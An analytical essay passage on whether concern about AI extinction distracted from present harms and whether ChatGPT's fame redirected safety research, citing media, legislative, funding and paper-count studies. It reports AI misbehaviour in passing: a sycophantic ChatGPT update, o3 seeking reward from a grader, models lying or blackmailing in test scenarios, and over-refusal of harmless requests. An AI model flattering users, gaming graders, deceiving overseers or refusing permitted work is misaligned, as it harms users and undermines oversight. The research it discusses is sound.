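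The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this work that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, which doesn't test the effect of years of such coverage. The control group had also lived through about ten months of real extinction stories before the first experiment began.

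The larger gap is that findings about individuals may not apply to institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but an editor has one front page, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that funds one group has less money for the next. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention as still open.

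### Newspapers

Coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that the language of warning became up to three times as common. But total coverage also grew. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles on AI risks rose from 0.31% of *The Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, climbing especially sharply after 2022. Stories about extinction and stories about discrimination could therefore both increase, at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI.

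News coverage of AI's harms dealt mostly with subjects other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation. Privacy appeared in 13.6%, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and existential risk in 7.2%. Environmental harms, at 1.9%, were more plausibly neglected than any of these. The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and put about 15% of a checked sample into plainly wrong categories. They also combine the months before and after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether stories about discrimination became less common in the spring of 2023.

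*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small Swedish study, tracks change over time in 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. It classes 31 as arguments about short-term risks and 11 as arguments about long-term or existential risks. The rest weren't mainly about risk. Both kinds of argument became more common after ChatGPT's release, but the short-term pieces increased much more. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces.

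Two of the Swedish articles suggest that talk of extinction can also bring attention to present harms, by giving people who care about those harms something to argue against and a newspaper in which to do it. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, co-written by a member of the research team, whose headline translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems".

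### Legislatures and committees

Government documents show what officials chose to write about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 American federal documents on AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) similarly analysed reports by 18 state AI committees. Both papers used the same list of risks, so their findings can be roughly compared.

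| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, share with detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 49% | 22% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 23% | 39% | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 43% | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 26% | 0% |
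| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 19% | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 3% | 5% | 16% |

In the states, attention to present harms seems to have crowded out talk of extinction. Most state reports discussed discrimination, and none discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's. At the federal level, discrimination came up more than twice as often as runaway AI and was covered in more detail, though dangerous capabilities came up more often than either.

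The critics are right that federal documents contain little about jobs and almost nothing about concentrated power. Of 684 documents, 21 mentioned the concentration of power and only one proposed detailed measures. Talk of extinction probably isn't to blame, because runaway AI also got very little space. National security more likely drew attention away, since 415 of the documents dealt with it, more than with any other sector. The counts leave out general laws on discrimination or fraud that also apply to AI, and they cover the whole period together, so they can't show what changed after ChatGPT.

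Who gets to speak to lawmakers may matter more than the topic. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Yet one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, not speculative disasters. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the state's committee came from industry and three from civic groups, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. A company can shape a hearing on bias as easily as one on extinction, so changing the subject would not have removed the influence that Gebru and Bender object to.

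The clearest case of crowding out is the Bletchley summit. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said they did not mean to minimise present harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do address present harms. In the United States, President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, did so at least on paper. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, but his successor revoked it fifteen months later.

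### Grants

Funding is harder to track, and most of what is known concerns a single year. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. By a rough estimate, philanthropists gave less than that to AI safety in 2024.

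None of this suggests that work on present harms lost donors to work on extinction risk. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so the August 2023 grants may reflect choices made before the alarm about extinction, and the $200 million came with no timetable. The figures also don't show what the same foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction. A fair test would follow the same donors through 2026.

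### Harms from the chatbots themselves

Mass use of chatbots also produced harms that neither side had put first in early 2023. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

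That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress without any chatbot, and some may have got useful help from one. The figure therefore indicates how many vulnerable people the replies could affect, but it doesn't measure the harm they cause.

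ChatGPT's launch is only partly responsible. Character.AI was already open to the public, and teenagers would have found chatbots to confide in even if OpenAI had waited fifteen weeks for GPT-4. The launch did much to make talking to a machine an ordinary habit, but that head start explains little of what happened two or three years later.

These cases support Brauner and Chan's point about common causes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their worst ideas. The company said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Researchers had long feared that a model trained on human approval would learn to please people instead of helping them. In this case, that fault endangered vulnerable users within days.

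Harms like these also seem to move the public more than extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to welcome attention to present harms. The risk for them is that "AI safety" now covers both teenagers' conversations with chatbots and human extinction, so a politician who has dealt with one can claim to have dealt with AI safety. Vague language makes this easier, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that unexplained references to "AI risks" became more frequent after the launch.

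In California, at least, concern about catastrophic risks did not displace concern about present harms. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from frontier models, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Altman had argued in January 2023 that society should start dealing with such problems while the stakes were low. Children had died by the time California, where OpenAI is based, passed SB 243, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

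## Did ChatGPT's fame steer safety research toward the wrong problems?

Some people inside AI safety also think attention has gone to the wrong dangers. They say the field grew mainly where chatbots are visible and profitable: making models refuse dangerous requests, stopping users from tricking them, reducing offensive output and testing current products. In their view, theory and research on future systems that might deceive their overseers grew less. Counts of papers and staff support part of this complaint. But the pattern is due more to language models turning out to work than to ChatGPT's fame.

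### Counting papers and people by subject

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It mainly criticizes safety research for ignoring harm to Black people, but its data also show what the field does study. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety research, 160 date from 2020 to 2022 and the other 2,022 from 2023 to 2025. The table's paper counts are approximate because they come from multiplying Silva's shares by the yearly totals.

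| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (420 papers) |
| Attacking, testing or constraining models | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (770 papers) |
| Agent foundations | 18% (6 papers) | 0.6% (8 papers) |

Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed agents reason, was MIRI's speciality. The conferences accepted about six papers on it a year throughout, but its share fell sharply because the total number of papers grew. The 2020 shares are based on only 34 papers, so reclassifying two or three of them would noticeably change the trend.

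Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest subject over the six years, with 761 papers. It fits the complaint badly because users never see this work, it probably earns companies little, and it might one day expose a model that is hiding its intentions. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, fits much better and had 422 papers.

Only 14 papers were mainly about scheming or deception. Another 11 tested for dangerous capabilities, and just two dealt with control, meaning ways to stop an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. These counts leave out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of this research appears.

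*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), however, counts 100 of the field's roughly 600 technical staff at three organisations that specialise in evaluating models: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of their work is testing for dangerous abilities and deception. It counts about eight people working on agent foundations, after MIRI closed a technical programme listed with ten staff.

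The result also depends on what counts as safety research. Another team had classified many of the same conference papers, and Silva's method accepted only 27% of those the team had labeled as safety. Most of the papers it rejected concerned general reliability or other machine learning topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the wider literature, found that a significant portion of papers dealt with safe reinforcement learning. Chatbots look much less dominant if all this work is included.

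Company research follows company interests more closely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It classed 39% as work on better human feedback and 24% as interpretability. One paper concerned model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, and none concerned control.

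Delaney and his co-authors also considered how each kind of research could help companies improve their reputations, comply with regulation and make more useful products. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained several models to please a known party in 2026 to check their method for studying reward-seeking.

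Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make almost the opposite complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, arguing that researchers neglect the products people use. They looked at 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Using keyword searches, they found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. If ChatGPT's fame had set the agenda, these subjects should have received more attention.

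### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, the researcher John Wentworth compares his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected and tries to explain why.

Most of his explanation is about which researchers stay in the field. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate between AI systems and soon gets modest results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing something, though it is hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

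A small example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those remaining in the first group and a tenth of those remaining in the second give up. After three years, about 12 people still work on hard problems and 73 on easy ones.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid the hard problems without noticing. His example is a researcher who realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. If it did, trial and error would stop working because the overseers would no longer see the failures. She can't see how to start on this problem, so she goes back to something easier and justifies the switch later.

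AI companies also select for safety views that let them keep racing. Wentworth describes a chief executive named Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's views rule out racing, but Paul's might just permit it, so Sam adopts a distorted version of Paul's.

Wentworth doesn't mention ChatGPT in this account. He mainly blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks the typical science undergraduates who join lack the technical background for the central problems, and he would rather recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. A cheap and capable chatbot could have worsened the problem he describes by letting anyone get publishable results within weeks, but developers' access to GPT-3 had already made much of this possible.

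Wentworth's readers disagreed sharply. One reviewer argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of a career. An organiser of the theory conference he held up as a model thought blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* gave another reason for theory's decline: when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that its whole approach was doomed. MIRI's retreat began in late 2020, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

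Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might also be the right ones, so his selection argument can't show that the field has gone wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt that researchers would notice if it had.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A more measurable version of the charge is that much "safety" progress is really progress in capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this in three steps:

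- They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge.
- They standardised the scores and found the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
- For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on safety and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

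The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated any correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing stronger AI | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
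| Winning users' votes against another chatbot | 62% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the higher scores as improved safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

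These results do not fit the streetlight complaint very well. Jailbreak resistance, a typical chatbot problem, was distinct from capability. Benchmarks for overseeing systems smarter than people, which is much closer to the field's central worry, were among the least distinct from it. Ren and colleagues also consider alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, so they would move the field further from what Wentworth wants.

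These critics are too hard on research into oversight. A typical experiment tests whether a weaker judge, with some help, can supervise a stronger model on difficult questions. The important result is how much the help improves the judge's decisions, which a model's own score on those questions doesn't measure. Their advice on other subjects is sounder. They say safety researchers should work on faults that persist or get worse as models improve, rather than on faults that disappear.

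Later tests mostly support the warning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with one another. The accuracy score on a bias test called BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, yet it tracked reasoning better than it tracked other bias tests. The general pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

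Refusal is an exception, but a good refusal score can partly reflect a general reluctance to help. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Similarly, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of 134 models, found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities, one of which was how strict a model is about refusing.

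The most relevant test for people worried about deception is in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). Wang, Han and colleagues measured how well models avoided carrying out harmful tasks when acting as agents. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, this measure had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, but its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios was only +0.13, which could easily be chance.

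The study covered only 19 models, so it could have missed a moderate link. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model trained to refuse its users' worst requests will also behave well on its own initiative. If researchers spend most of their effort on refusals, they leave a gap in the study of what models do without being asked.

### Does RLHF hide failures?

The methods that made chatbots presentable may also have made their deeper faults harder to find, because RLHF corrects only what raters notice. This was a familiar worry by 2023, when Casper and colleagues surveyed RLHF's limits. Delaney and colleagues cite that survey for a central difficulty, which is that people find an AI's answers harder to judge as it becomes more capable.

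Christiano replied that models without RLHF remain available for study, and that companies would otherwise have used some other quick fix. But he rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment. He thought each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. Many papers on chatbot refusals would be hard to justify by that standard.

Evidence since 2023 supports the critics' claims about RLHF's side effects. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse than untuned models at judging how likely their answers were to be right, with calibration error 11.5% higher on average. More capable chat models also repeated users' opinions more often when tested, but untuned models showed a very similar trend, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is clearer evidence, because users' approval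 had helped shape it.

The reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 suggests that the problem extends beyond RLHF, because the model was seeking a high score from an automatic grader, not approval from human raters. Critics of RLHF feared this kind of model, one that behaves well because it expects a good score.

The same study also supports Christiano. The researchers compared copies of the model from different stages of training and could see the reward-seeking grow, so the training had not destroyed the evidence. Those copies belonged to OpenAI, however. Outsiders can retrain models whose weights are public, but for the strongest private models, Christiano's reply holds only if the companies keep the earlier versions and let someone study them.

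RLHF has not made everyone complacent. By late 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their own companies' unreleased models. The public is more likely to be misled because it sees only the polite finished product.

### The right systems, but perhaps the wrong questions

The best defence of the field's direction is that language models did become the path to highly capable AI. In 2022 a researcher could reasonably have chosen to study agents trained in games, or theory meant to apply to any AI design, but would now know less about the systems that companies are using to automate research and prove famous theorems.

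*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a related argument from the history of deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often "dumb hacks", and the essay argues that alignment will probably advance the same way. Experiments on language models have since exposed lying, blackmail and reward-seeking, which earlier researchers could only predict. This is good evidence that alignment needs experiments, but it doesn't show that experiments will be enough once a model can outwit the people running them.

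The defence also justifies only the choice of system to study. A researcher can try to raise a language model's refusal score by two points or find out whether the same model lies to its supervisor. So someone can welcome the field's move to language models and still think too many researchers are asking the less important questions.

### Fame, money and models that worked

Public attention, company funding and the success of language models could have produced this pattern. ChatGPT's launch increased the attention and the funding, but language models would have worked just as well without it.

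Public attention probably drew in many researchers, but there is little sign that it determined what they studied. The conference papers that Silva classed as AI ethics, which deal with the harms the public is most likely to encounter, stayed between 5% and 7% of the total from 2020 to 2025. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people, both before and after the end of 2022. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of the total in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Because conferences take months to review papers, that timing fits the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 equally well.

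Company funding explains more. Companies did a large share of their research on human feedback, which makes products better as well as safer. They had published no papers on control by mid-2024, when control had less commercial use. ChatGPT's success gave companies more money and a stronger reason to spend it on research that also improved their products. But OpenAI was already selling a model trained to follow instructions in January 2022, and any company with a chatbot would have needed similar research.

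The success of language models explains more of the shift in safety research than fame or profit does. It gives researchers a reason to switch to studying them even if they have no product to sell and no interest in publicity. It also fits the growth of interpretability, which neither fame nor profit explains well. Even without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have given researchers the same reason fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release date. But without OpenAI's earlier bet on scale, they might have spent several more years on other kinds of AI.

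The right response depends on the cause. Quieter launches would do little to change what researchers study. If company money is the problem, governments and philanthropists can fund the subjects that companies neglect. Delaney and his co-authors hoped funders would use their count this way. If researchers moved because language models worked, most of them were right to move, but the field still needs some protection against the possibility that AGI won't be a language model. The approximately eight people working on agent foundations provide very little.
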